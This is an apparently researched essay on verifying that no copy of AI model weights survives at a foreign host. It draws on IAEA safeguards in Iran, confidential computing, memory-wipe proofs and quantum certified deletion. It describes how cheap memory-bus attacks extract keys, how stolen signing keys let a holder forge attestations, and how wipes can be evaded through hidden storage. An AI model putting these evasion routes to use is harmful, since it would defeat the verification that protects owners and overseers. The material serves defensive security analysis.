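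In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. The agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 of them. For another 61, it concluded only that declared material had remained in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material. It also limited its conclusion to declared material for 31 states without an Additional Protocol. It drew no conclusion for 15 states whose outdated agreements gave it too little information.

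The figures for 2025 are almost the same. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* reports 75 states with the broader conclusion and 63 still under evaluation. The agency again withheld the conclusion from Ukraine because the war prevented inspectors from checking some material that the country had declared. Ukraine was cooperating, and inspectors had found nothing that suggested a proliferation problem, but finding nothing is weak evidence about places they could not reach.

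An inspector of model weights could usefully adopt this practice. If an inspection of a data center finds no discrepancies, the inspector could accurately report that all declared copies are present and that it has reached no conclusion about whether others exist, although this would disappoint the host.

### Seals and cameras

Inspectors can't remeasure every container on every visit, so they rely on what they call continuity of knowledge. They measure a container once, then attach a seal that nobody can open without leaving a sign. Some electronic seals also log when someone opened them, and cameras film the room between visits. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the recording has no gap, the inspectors can assume that the contents are what they last measured.

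The agency traditionally decided how often to inspect nuclear material by how long a state would need to make it usable in a weapon. Natural and low-enriched uranium need a lot of further work, so once a year was enough. Inspectors should normally verify highly enriched uranium every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

By the same reasoning, inspectors would have to check a model's weights every few minutes, before anyone could finish copying them. Visits could not be that frequent, so the owner would need people or cameras watching all the time.

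### Iran's missing year and a half

In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended inspectors' access to the workshops where it makes centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors could still count declared uranium, but without the protocol the agency could not give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared material.

On June 12, 2025, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. The United States joined the attacks on June 22, and the agency decided to withdraw all its inspectors by the end of the month.

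The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on June 13, 2025, including 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this more highly enriched material and relied on Iran's information and past operating records for the other 8 kg. With further enrichment, the 440.9 kg would be enough for ten bombs. But in the same document, published a year after the strikes, the agency says it has no information about the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of the stockpile.

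The agency reached this position in less than three months. By September 2025, its director general had reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge, according to the European Union (2025). The E3 (Britain, France and Germany) (2025) noted that the agency could, for the first time, offer no conclusion or assurance about Iran's nuclear program.

In November, the IAEA (2025) said inspectors had returned to many of the sites that the strikes had not hit. Those visits ended on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked again. Since then, inspectors appear to have visited only the Bushehr power plant, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel. In September, the agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Iran International's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council for first time* (2026).

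In its newest assessment, from November 13, the agency still didn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran said it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack. Six days later, the United States and the three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

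Other evidence can partly make up for the lack of inspections. In February 2026 the agency used satellite images to observe regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. The vehicles might have been there to remove uranium, or to repair or fortify the entrance. The agency and Western governments believe that most of the material still exists, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Washington has also offered up to $20 million for information on the program. Informants might know things that satellites can't see, but a reward that large also attracts people who make up information.

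The IAEA has not accused Iran of diverting the stockpile, but in January 2026 it warned that without reports and access, it would be unable to conclude that there had been no diversion. For 2025, it drew no conclusion about previously declared material at key Iranian sites, including the highly enriched uranium, according to *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026). Because inspectors have not been able to examine that material, the agency cannot even report that it found no sign of diversion.

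Iran could still resolve much of the uncertainty by letting inspectors back in. If they found 440.9 kg of uranium at the right enrichment, the worst fears about that stockpile would mostly go away, because the same uranium cannot also be in a secret plant. A shortfall would be harder to interpret, since the bombing could have buried or scattered some of the uranium. Centrifuges would be even harder to account for, because Iran has been free to make them without inspectors present since early 2021, and inspectors cannot calculate from physics how many there should be.

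### What carries over to weights

Unlike uranium, a file can be in many places at once. Suppose a developer delivers a one-terabyte file to a host, and the host makes five copies. An inspector who draws up a balance will find that one file went in and one file is there, so the missing quantity is zero, just as it would be at an honest host. A better measurement of the tails could have settled the matter in the uranium table, but better measurement can't reveal copied weights, because the file balance is already exact.

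Gaps in custody are also much more serious for model weights than for uranium. Inspectors who lose track of a cylinder of uranium can weigh it again, but checking a file again won't show whether someone copied it. An owner who loses continuity of knowledge over weights can't restore it, even if the host cooperates fully afterward.

A host's cooperation is also weaker evidence than a state's. North Korea had reason to become less cooperative, because more access would probably have exposed more of what it had done. Inspectors can therefore learn something from whether a state accepts or refuses inspections. A host using copy-then-comply can agree to every inspection, so an inspector would learn little about copies from the kind of openness that was good evidence about South Africa's uranium.

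Copies of model weights are also easier to conceal than nuclear material. Handling uranium tends to leave particles that inspectors can find with environmental samples, and moving a large stockpile requires vehicles. A drive holding the weights leaves no such particles, and a person can carry it in a pocket.

An inspector can, however, count the hardware, because storage drives are physical objects. The inspector could list every drive by serial number when it enters the building, seal the servers, and later check that each listed drive is still there or was destroyed under supervision. This would be a material balance of drives, not weights. It would catch an employee who walked off with a listed drive but not one who brought in an unlisted drive and took it home again, so the inspector would also have to search people at the door and control the network cables. Proposals for AI inspection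 that rely on counting chips also benefit from tracking physical objects, but inspectors can't tell from a chip count how many copies of a model exist.

Seals, cameras and guards are therefore the IAEA methods that apply best to model weights. They can support a claim of *no opportunity* to copy the weights until the first gap in monitoring long enough for copying, whatever causes it. The inspectors in Iran left because staying was too dangerous, and guards at a data center under attack would leave for the same reason. An owner should decide before delivery what will happen to the weights when the guards leave.

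## Hardware that is meant to keep weights secret from whoever holds it

Chip makers offer a technology called confidential computing, which in principle lets an owner run a model on someone else's machine without that person being able to read the weights. The owner encrypts the weights before sending them, so the holder can copy only the encrypted file. The decryption key stays in another country on the owner's server, which releases it only to a machine that has proved what hardware and software it is running. If this worked against the holder, an owner whose guards had to leave could stop releasing the key, and the drives left behind would pose much less risk.

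### How the key reaches the machine

The machine needs a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor and memory that the machine's operator cannot read. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that a TEE separates who runs the chip (a cloud company) from who secures it (a processor maker) and who controls the data (the customer). Intel sells two versions, SGX for single programs and TDX for whole virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. AMD's version for virtual machines is SEV-SNP. Nvidia's accelerators also have a confidential mode, but it works only with a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*).

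Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe how AMD's version works. While the protected virtual machine is starting, a small security processor on the chip computes a fingerprint of the software. It adds one page of memory at a time:

$$D_i = H(D_{i-1},\ H(\text{page}_i),\ \text{address}_i,\ \ldots)$$

Here $H$ is a cryptographic hash, $D_i$ is the fingerprint after $i$ pages, and the dots stand for each page's type and permissions. Each fingerprint depends on the one before, so changing a single byte or loading the pages in a different order changes the final fingerprint.

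The virtual machine then makes a new pair of keys, a public one that locks messages and a private one that opens them, and requests an attestation from the security processor. This signed report contains the fingerprint, the chip's unique number, the version of its internal software, settings such as whether debugging is on, and a hash of the new public key. The signing key derives from fuses that AMD sets in the factory, and AMD's certificates let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip. The accelerator produces a similar report. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a chain of checks that starts from a key fused into the GPU and lets the GPU run only software that Nvidia has signed.

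The owner's server checks both reports. If the fingerprint matches the software the owner approved and the settings are right, the server encrypts the weights' decryption key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. An operator who intercepts the message gets only the encrypted key. Oesch and colleagues regard this check before the key's release as the most useful thing a TEE does for models on remote devices.

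Finally, the virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and passes them to the accelerators over an encrypted link. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that pairs Intel processors with Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and also encrypts the links between the GPUs.

### The conditions for "no usable copy"

If everything worked as described, the holder could copy its disks but could not read the weights without the key. A 256-bit key has about $10^{77}$ possible values, and a computer that tried a trillion trillion of them every second would need around $10^{45}$ years to find the right one. The holder would be in the same position as China was with the cipher machines left aboard the EP-3E, which were of little use without the next day's keys. The inspector would therefore have no reason to search for copies.

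The owner can claim that there is *no usable copy* only if three conditions hold for as long as the weights are worth stealing. The readable weights must exist only inside protected memory, that memory must resist attack by someone with physical access and tools, and the signing key must stay inside the chip. If the key leaks, a valid attestation does not prove anything about the machine that sent it.

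The approved software must also keep the weights from leaking. An attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is secure, so a program with a back door still gets an accurate fingerprint. Asad and colleagues add that the fingerprint covers only what the machine loads at the start, not programs it fetches later. Verifying that a computation is correct also does not keep the weights secret. Oesch and colleagues discuss a system called Slalom, which checks that an untrusted accelerator has done its arithmetic correctly, but the accelerator still has access to the weights.

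The decryption key must also stay secret. It could leak from the owner's server. The holder can also record the encrypted message that delivered the key and decrypt it years later if somebody breaks the public-key method that protected it.

### The attacker that the designers left out

According to Asad and colleagues, the parties that a user of SEV-SNP has to trust include AMD and whoever physically hosts the running hardware, who must refrain from invasive attacks on it. In a commercial cloud, this host is usually the same company that operates the software, so users have to trust the company not to attack the hardware physically, even though SEV-SNP is designed to protect them from that company as the machine's administrator.

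Speed was a large part of why designers gave up resistance to physical attack. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), they accepted this loss in exchange for TEEs that slow a computer down very little. For most customers that was a sensible trade. A hospital renting servers worries about hackers and rogue administrators. It has less reason to fear a physical attack by a large cloud company, which would risk its whole business by attaching laboratory equipment to a customer's machine.

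An AI developer that sends weights abroad may worry about the host itself, or about a government that can give the host orders. For that developer, the excluded attacker is the one that matters most.

### Attacks for less than the price of a laptop

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks on TEEs that each used a device attached to the server's memory. Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000.

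| Attack | Research teams | Systems affected | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and Birmingham | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to protected memory, with the ability to corrupt or replay it |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Up to $1,000 | Secrets from protected memory, including an SGX signing key |
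| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory, and Nvidia's confidential mode indirectly | Under $1,000 | Cryptographic keys, including signing keys from fully updated machines |

TEE.fail extended the problem to more recent servers, which use the newer DDR5 memory. KU Leuven gives the cost of Battering RAM and says that limited access to a server's motherboard was enough. The Hacker News (2025) lists the systems Battering RAM affects. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the equipment for Battering RAM and WireTap at between $50 and $1,000. Another article in The Hacker News (2025) gives the figures for TEE.fail and reports that the researchers took keys from AMD machines with ciphertext hiding switched on. AMD had added that feature to stop the operator's software from seeing protected memory even in encrypted form, and it closes that route,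 but it did not stop someone with physical access to the hardware.

The vendors did not dispute the results. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) says the work does not change Intel's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. SecurityWeek reported that AMD took the same view. AMD planned no firmware update, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for blockchain researchers.

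This is at least consistent, because the companies had never promised to stop such attacks. Asad and colleagues argue that the results confirm the decision to exclude physical attacks. That is fair to the engineers, but a developer that reads only the marketing could easily miss the exclusion. NVIDIA's product page *Confidential AI Solutions* says that the confidential mode preserves the confidentiality of deployed models. Oesch and colleagues recommend that any claim of physical protection state which attacks were tested, which the design stops and which it ignores.

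Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the encryption engine built into the processor, which only new hardware can change. Intel once sold a sturdier design in consumer chips but discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Sakurai concludes that, as of 2026, waiting for a robust fix was not realistic. The vendors have made smaller changes. In response to a 2024 attack, AMD chips now check memory at start-up and report the result in the attestation. The team behind that attack also developed Battering RAM, which works despite the vendors' software fixes.

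In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reported that software alone was enough to extract the root secret from which AMD's first SEV-SNP processors derive their signing keys. Someone who has this secret can sign a report stating that a chip runs the latest, repaired firmware when it runs an old, vulnerable version. The owner of the weights can protect itself by checking the chip's generation and refusing to send keys to this one.

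### When the holder can sign its own evidence

Reading one machine's memory exposes whatever is in that machine. Taking its signing key is worse, because the holder can then forge attestations that the owner cannot tell from real ones. The forum post describes a forged Intel report with nonsensical fingerprints that passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. TEE.fail also showed that extracted keys let an attacker run AI workloads with no protection while passing Nvidia's checks.

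A holder with such a key could therefore answer the owner's server from an ordinary machine. The server would receive a valid report, release the decryption key, and log the exchange as successful. The holder could then decrypt the weights and write them to a drive.

Attestation escapes the copy-then-comply argument only if a dishonest holder cannot produce the same evidence as an honest one, and a holder who has the signing key can. By the formula for inspections, a valid report multiplies the odds of cheating by $e$, the probability that a holder who wants to cheat has managed to extract a key. A 10% suspicion therefore falls to 0.01% if $e$ is one in a thousand, falls to 5.3% if $e$ is one half, and stays at 10% if $e$ is 1. The equipment costs less than $1,000 and researchers have published their results, so for a state's intelligence service $e$ is probably close to 1 on the affected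 machines.

AMD's current chips protect their signing keys somewhat better than Intel's. Sakurai explains that Intel's SGX and TDX keep the signing key in main memory, where these attacks can reach it, while AMD's security processor holds its own keys. But a holder who can read the memory of an AMD virtual machine may not need to forge a signature, because that memory contains the key that decrypts the weights.

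Because attestations can be forged, an owner that relies on them also has to guard the hardware from the factory onward, even before it holds any weights. Access to an empty server's disks does no harm, but a holder left alone with its processor could extract the signing key, put everything back, and wait for the owner to start sending models. Firmware updates replace some signing keys, but a holder who still has the machine could extract the new one too.

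### Proving whose building it is

One response is to add a certificate of ownership to the attestation. In Sakurai's proposal, an organization signs the unique numbers of the chips it manages, so an owner can check whether a report comes from one of them. The check adds about five milliseconds on Intel's systems. Intel has a similar scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsements, and AMD issues signing keys to registered cloud companies. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of chips and their locations, and requires costly evidence for each entry, including visits by members and tamper-evident radio tags.

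These schemes stop a thief from passing off a server in a garage as one in a guarded data center. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the organization's own machines and relies on the organization to keep them out. If the developer fears that the organization itself will open the server, the certificate only confirms that the organization has the server.

The developer could use the same tool more effectively by issuing the certificates itself. It would list only chips that its own staff had escorted from the factory, and remove any chip as soon as there was a gap in custody. The holder would then need to extract a key from a listed chip, which would require touching a chip that somebody was watching, so the certificate's reliability would still depend on how well the chips were watched.

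### Memory inside the package

Main memory is exposed because it sits on removable modules. An accelerator's memory is harder to reach because the manufacturer stacks it next to the processor inside the same sealed package. Gu and colleagues note that the weights must be readable there while the chip is calculating, but that getting at them would mean opening the package and probing extremely dense connections. They consider this technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip. The confidential mode is not meant to protect against this kind of attack either.

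Sources disagree about whether the newer GPUs encrypt this memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that Nvidia's H100 does not and that its successor, the B100, does. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) says that in both generations the chip controls who may read the memory but leaves the contents unencrypted, because encrypting them would slow every calculation. A developer that plans to depend on the answer should get it from Nvidia in writing, and preferably have someone test it.

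The risk of destroying the chip would deter a thief with one stolen GPU more than a state with a full data center. Suppose a model is split over 32 accelerators, as in the Kimi K3 example, and one in 20 attempts to read a piece succeeds. The holder would destroy about 640 accelerators on average to get the whole model. At an assumed $40,000 each, that is about $26 million, a fraction of the hundreds of millions that training a frontier model can cost. Nobody has published a real success rate, and it may be far lower. The owner might also notice hundreds of accelerators dropping out of service, and could insist on getting every failed one back.

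In the usual arrangement, though, the holder can bypass the package, because the weights also pass through main memory, where the virtual machine holds the key and controls the GPU. Gu and colleagues warn that any compromise of this virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

Jain and colleagues propose a further software defence that shuffles the weights in the accelerator's memory, so that a raw capture is scrambled. They say they aim to make theft harder and do not promise secrecy. The capture would still contain all the weights, so a patient state might put them back in order. They also note that most models run without a confidential mode, which they attribute to delays of roughly 10% to 20%. Without that mode, the link between processor and accelerator carries readable data, and earlier researchers had reconstructed a neural network exactly just by monitoring the traffic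 on that link. NVIDIA now advertises that its Vera Rubin systems run almost as fast with encryption as without it. If that is right, operators have little excuse left for running valuable weights abroad with the protection switched off.

### Enclosures that erase their keys

Banks have long kept their most important keys in hardware security modules, small computers built to erase their secrets when somebody breaks in. The US government's standard for such devices, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. At Level 4, the device must detect penetration of its enclosure from any direction and immediately erase the unprotected keys inside. It must also stay secure at abnormal temperatures and voltages, which an attacker might use to disrupt the sensors.

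The same idea could protect weights. If the memory is encrypted, the enclosure has to erase only a key of 32 bytes.

Some designs use a physically unclonable function, or PUF, which derives a key from small manufacturing differences between chips. The key exists only while the chip has power, so somebody who takes apart a switched-off chip finds no stored key. In some experimental enclosures, the wrapping is the PUF, and cutting it permanently changes the key. This protection needs no battery. However, a running chip has to produce its key, and an attacker can then try to extract it like any other key. Making the chip hard to clone also does little to stop a holder, who already has the original.

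*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea furthest with a "secure weight module", which more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society ranked eighth among the most important projects in AI security. The module would put an entire accelerator in a tamper-resistant enclosure and hold the weights in a write-once store, with fixed pathways carrying them only to the arithmetic units. The chip could only run the model, and an independent monitor would raise a fault if it attempted anything else. The module would have no operating system to hack, whereas a present-day trusted execution environment (TEE) depends on dozens of components, any one of which can expose the weights if it fails.

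Nobody can buy such a module yet. Gekker and colleagues report that leading firms estimate tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years, and they expect the complete module to be several years away from production. FIPS 140-3 was not written explicitly with those states in mind, so even a Level 4 certificate would not show that a module could resist them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also lists protection against tampering by states among the problems that still need research.

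The engineering is also much harder than for a bank's module. A large accelerator gives off around a kilowatt of heat, which must escape through an enclosure that nothing may enter. The biggest models need dozens of accelerators, so the modules must exchange data over very fast encrypted links. The modules must also accept updates without being left open, even briefly. A holder who can send the model questions could use the answers to train an imitation, which Gekker and colleagues consider an unsolved problem for many uses.

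Elsewhere they are more hopeful about existing technology, writing that confidential computing lets developers run models on hardware they don't own while keeping control of the weights. That is true for a developer who trusts the host not to tamper with the hardware. But in their chapter on the secure weight module, they write that current TEEs were not built to withstand sustained attack by highly capable adversaries.

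### Switched off, running, and returned

How much an owner can claim depends on the state of the machine when the holder had it to itself.

The best case is a server that is switched off and has never received a key from the owner. Its disks contain ciphertext, and AMD's design explicitly treats people with access to powered-off hardware as adversaries. If a militia seizes a shipment of such servers from a truck, the owner can refuse all requests for the key and claim *no usable copy* with some confidence. The same holds for a server that ran under guard and was then switched off, provided that no readable copy had reached a disk and its memory had lost its contents before the guards left. In an evacuation, the guards have to cut the power before they leave, because withholding the key has no effect on a machine that already has it.

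Once the server is running, it contains the readable weights, and the holder may be able to extract them with inexpensive equipment. The owner can rule this out only by controlling the space around the machine, so it must again rely on a claim of *no opportunity*. Encryption makes that claim easier to support, because guards then mainly have to stop people from opening a server, and seals and cameras work well for that. If the weights are unencrypted, guards have to stop anybody from leaving with a drive, and a three-minute gap is enough to make a copy. TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes according to the forum post, though a practiced team might be quicker. Attaching a device to the memory normally requires switching the server off, so the owner can also treat an unexplained restart as an alarm and withhold the key until somebody it trusts has looked inside.

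The hardest case is a server that comes back after a gap in custody. It will probably pass every electronic check, including attestation, but this is weak evidence because a holder who extracted the signing key can fake the results. If the server was running when the guards lost sight of it, the owner should presume that the holder has the weights. If it was off and held no decryption key, the weights on it are still safe, but the owner should not send it new ones because the holder may have copied the signing key or left a device inside. Replacing the processors and memory costs far less than losing the next model, but somebody still has to inspect the rest of the machine.

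A good enclosure would improve this last case more than the others. Suppose the owner stores a secret in it before delivery, and the enclosure erases the secret when anybody opens it. If the secret is still there after a gap of a month, either nobody has opened the enclosure or somebody has opened it without triggering the erasure. That is evidence about what happened during the gap, which examining an ordinary server cannot provide. Its strength depends on how likely the enclosure was to erase the secret if this particular holder opened it, and a state could buy a dozen identical modules and practice on them first.

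## Proofs that a device has erased its memory, and quantum proofs of deletion

Cryptographers have looked for proofs of deletion that do not depend on a witness, an oath or a sealed box. A protocol from 2010 lets a device prove that it has overwritten its whole memory. A quantum scheme from 2019 lets someone who received an encrypted message prove that they have given up any chance of reading it. Both proofs are sound under their stated assumptions, but the erasure proof covers only one device, and the quantum proof covers only data the holder could not yet read. Neither can show that a company kept no copy of the weights after running a model on ordinary chips.

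### Filling the memory with noise

An inspector who reads a drive relies on the drive's own electronics to report its contents. Whoever holds the drive could alter those electronics to return a zero for every cell while the drive still stores a model. Returning zeros takes almost no memory, so nearly all of the drive would remain available for the model.

Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, proposed using random numbers instead of zeros. If the device has $n$ bits of memory, the inspector sends it $n$ random bits. The device overwrites its memory with them and then sends them back. Random data can't be compressed, so storing it fills the whole memory. A device that kept $b$ bits of its old contents would have to guess about $b$ of the random bits, and would succeed with probability $2^{-b}$. For 100 bits, that is less than one in $10^{30}$.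 A faster computer wouldn't help, because no calculation can recover discarded random bits.

Sending all the noise back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also describe a shorter reply, a fingerprint of the noise that requires a key. The key is the last part of the noise, so the device can't start computing the fingerprint until it has stored everything else. With an ordinary fingerprint, the device could compute it as the noise arrived and discard each piece after using it. On a wireless sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the noise took about 59 seconds, and computing the fingerprint took between 28 and 95 seconds depending on the method.

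An AI system has far more memory. Filling 100 TB at 10 GB a second takes

$$\frac{100{,}000\ \text{GB}}{10\ \text{GB/s}} = 10{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 2.8\ \text{hours},$$

and the system can do no other work in the meantime.

The inspector can save time on the reply by requesting random pieces of the noise. Suppose the holder has kept a 1 TB model on the 100 TB system, so that 1% of the noise is missing. The system passes one check with probability 99%, but it passes 500 checks with probability $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. With 1,000 checks, the probability falls to about 0.004%. For a copy inside the memory under test, the inspector can therefore bring the detection probability $d$ as close to 1 as desired by adding checks.

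### What the proof assumes

Perito and Tsudik wanted to remove malicious software from cheap sensors, and their assumptions suit that purpose. The inspector knows how much memory the device has. The attacker is a program inside the device, so it can't add or change hardware. The device gets no outside help during the test, a condition they call "radio silence."

Unlike a virus, the owner of a data center can plug in an extra drive. If the owner declares 100 TB of memory but has 101 TB, they can fill the declared memory with random data, pass the test and keep the model on the extra terabyte. Perito and Tsudik acknowledge in a footnote that checking a device with software alone is impossible in general if someone can modify its hardware.

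The holder could also get help during the test by sending the noise to another machine and fetching pieces when the inspector asks for them. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) note in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that this defeats the earlier protocols completely. Inspectors could prevent it by jamming radio signals or putting the device in a metal enclosure that blocks them. In Bursuc and colleagues' protocol, the inspector instead asks for random pieces of the noise, times the device's answers, and rejects any that arrive late enough to have come from a distant helper. They prove that the test is secure as long as communication with the helper is slow enough.

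Timing doesn't help if the holder copied the model to another drive before the test, because the device can then erase its memory and pass without help. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines secure erasure as requiring that, at some step of the protocol, the device's entire writable memory matches the inspector's data. A holder who copies the model the day before the test and reloads it the day after can still satisfy this definition.

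These protocols also do not aim to make data unrecoverable in a laboratory. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, distinguish that aim from removing malware, which does not require defeating advanced forensics. An owner worried that someone could recover traces of overwritten weights would still want to destroy the drives.

### Wiping the memory of AI servers

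In several later protocols, the inspector avoids sending so much noise by sending a short random seed, from which the device computes the noise. Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven erasure protocols on three microcontrollers, each with less than half a megabyte of memory. All were feasible, although slow devices took several seconds, and none was best in every setting. The guarantees also differ greatly. One seed-based protocol from 2014 can guarantee erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. On a 100 TB system, that would leave about 97 TB where the holder might still store a model.

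Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* applies the method of Bursuc and colleagues to AI hardware. The device fills each location $n$ with a number called a label, which it computes from the location's own number and several earlier labels:

$$L(n) = H(n,\ L(p_1),\ \ldots,\ L(p_k)).$$

Here $H$ is a hash function and $p_1$ to $p_k$ are the locations that $n$ depends on. A device that discarded a label to make room for something else would have to recompute the labels leading up to it. The device has a millisecond to answer, enough for its processor to compute about 40,900 hashes. The test uses only labels that would take at least 65,536 hashes to recompute, so a device that answers in time must have stored them.

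Unlike truly random noise, this requires the inspector to know how fast the holder can compute. A hidden chip that ran the hash function 1.7 times as fast as the known processor could recreate a missing label in time.

Amodo Design wiped more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of main memory on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, and all of an attached solid-state drive. It estimated from tests on Nvidia's H200 accelerators that wiping a server tray with the newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes, not counting its disks. Including 15 TB of disks could raise the time to more than 24 hours. Solid-state drives slow down during long writes, and the one in the test averaged 160 MiB a second instead of the advertised 4,000 MB a second. The 2.8 hours in the example above is therefore optimistic unless the system can write to many drives at once.

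Amodo Design also warns that the inspector has to wipe everything at the same time. If the inspector wipes one disk after another, the holder can move the data to whichever disk is not being wiped. The holder can also move data between neighboring servers, and the network switches that connect them have memory too.

Some memory has to be left unwiped to hold the software that does the wiping. Amodo Design expects to get this amount below 1 GiB, which is about a thousandth of a large model. But if every server keeps that much, a cluster of a thousand servers could store a whole model in the unwiped memory. Solid-state drives also contain more flash memory than their advertised capacity, often about 7% more, to replace worn-out cells. On 15 TB of drives, that is roughly another terabyte. A holder who can rewrite the drives' internal software might be able to keep a model there.

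### Why the designers of AI treaties want this

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shows where memory wiping might fit into an agreement between rival states such as the United States and China. It assumes that the holder owns both the data center and the models. The inspector wants to know whether the machines are doing any undeclared work, such as secretly training a forbidden model. Instruments on the network cables record fingerprints of the traffic, and the inspector later has a random sample of the work repeated to see whether it matches the fingerprints. The design includes memory wiping as an optional way to check that a machine has no room for an undeclared model or a half-finished training run.

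Cankaya treats physical security as a prerequisite. Inspectors continuously monitor the outer perimeter, the cables of their own instruments, who enters the building and which devices those people touch. Sensors check for suspicious radio or acoustic signals, and inspectors examine equipment at random. Seals and signing keys inside chips are useful extra layers, but the design doesn't rely on them alone, because Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon make hardware fully tamper-proof against a capable state.

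Cankaya estimates that a server reads its own memory in about 100 nanoseconds and takes one or two microseconds to fetch data from another server. An instrument close to the server should be able to detect the difference, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration of this. The alternative is to unplug the servers from one another during the test. The paper also lists leftover capacity in flash memory as an open problem.

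These designs have an easier task than proving that nobody kept a copy of some weights. Training a large model in secret takes many chips and a lot of time, so the inspector has many chances to notice. Cankaya argues that a state hiding its cheating has to avoid detection every time, so several imperfect checks together can deter it. Copying weights takes only a few minutes, and the host has to avoid detection only once.

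For an owner sending weights abroad, wiping has two more modest uses. Before delivery, it could remove malicious software from the servers, which is close to what Perito and Tsudik had in mind, though it would not remove a hardware implant. After the agreement ends, it would erase forgotten copies from caches and backups in the memory under test, even if the host didn't know about them. A full wipe could have caught an oversight like the one in the Swiss prosecutors' archive if the archive had been among the devices wiped.

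Wiping could also complete a record of unbroken custody. If guards had controlled every door and cable since before the weights arrived, the weights could be only on machines inside the building. Wiping all of those machines would then show that this holder had kept no copy, though most of the evidence would come from the guards.

### A file that nobody can copy

*Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) compares encryption to a locked safe. If Alice gives Bob the safe without its key and he later returns it unopened, she can be sure that he will never read what is inside, even if he finds the key. An encrypted file offers no such assurance, because Bob can return it and keep a copy, and "a copy of the ciphertext is just as good as the original ciphertext." The paper's scheme prevents this by putting part of the encrypted message into quantum states, which Bob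 can't copy.

A qubit is the smallest unit of quantum information, for example a single particle of light. A sender can encode a bit in the direction in which the light vibrates, using one of two encodings. In the upright encoding, horizontal means 0 and vertical means 1. In the diagonal encoding, leaning one way means 0 and leaning the other way means 1. The receiver measures the qubit with either an upright or a diagonal detector. If the detector matches the encoding, the receiver gets the correct bit and the qubit is unchanged. If it doesn't match, the result is random and the original bit is lost.

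Someone who doesn't know the encoding can't solve this by copying the qubit first and measuring each copy differently. Write $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ for the two upright states. One of the diagonal states is an equal combination of them, $(|0\rangle + |1\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$. Suppose a machine copies upright states perfectly, turning $|0\rangle$ into $|0\rangle|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ into $|1\rangle|1\rangle$. By the rules of quantum mechanics, what it does to a combination follows from what it does to each part, so the diagonal state becomes

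$$\frac{|0\rangle|0\rangle + |1\rangle|1\rangle}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

But two real copies of the diagonal state would be

$$\frac{|0\rangle|0\rangle + |0\rangle|1\rangle + |1\rangle|0\rangle + |1\rangle|1\rangle}{2},$$

which is a different state. A machine that copies upright qubits correctly therefore fails on diagonal ones. Physicists call this the no-cloning theorem. It does not apply to an ordinary file, because every bit in the file is in effect upright and everybody knows it.

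### Deleting by measuring the wrong way

Certified deletion uses both encodings. In a simplified version with six qubits, the sender randomly chooses an encoding and a bit for each qubit and keeps the list of encodings secret as part of the key.

| Qubit | Encoding | Bit | Result when the holder deletes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upright | 1 | Random | Hides the message |
| 2 | Diagonal | 0 | 0 | Check |
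| 3 | Diagonal | 1 | 1 | Check |
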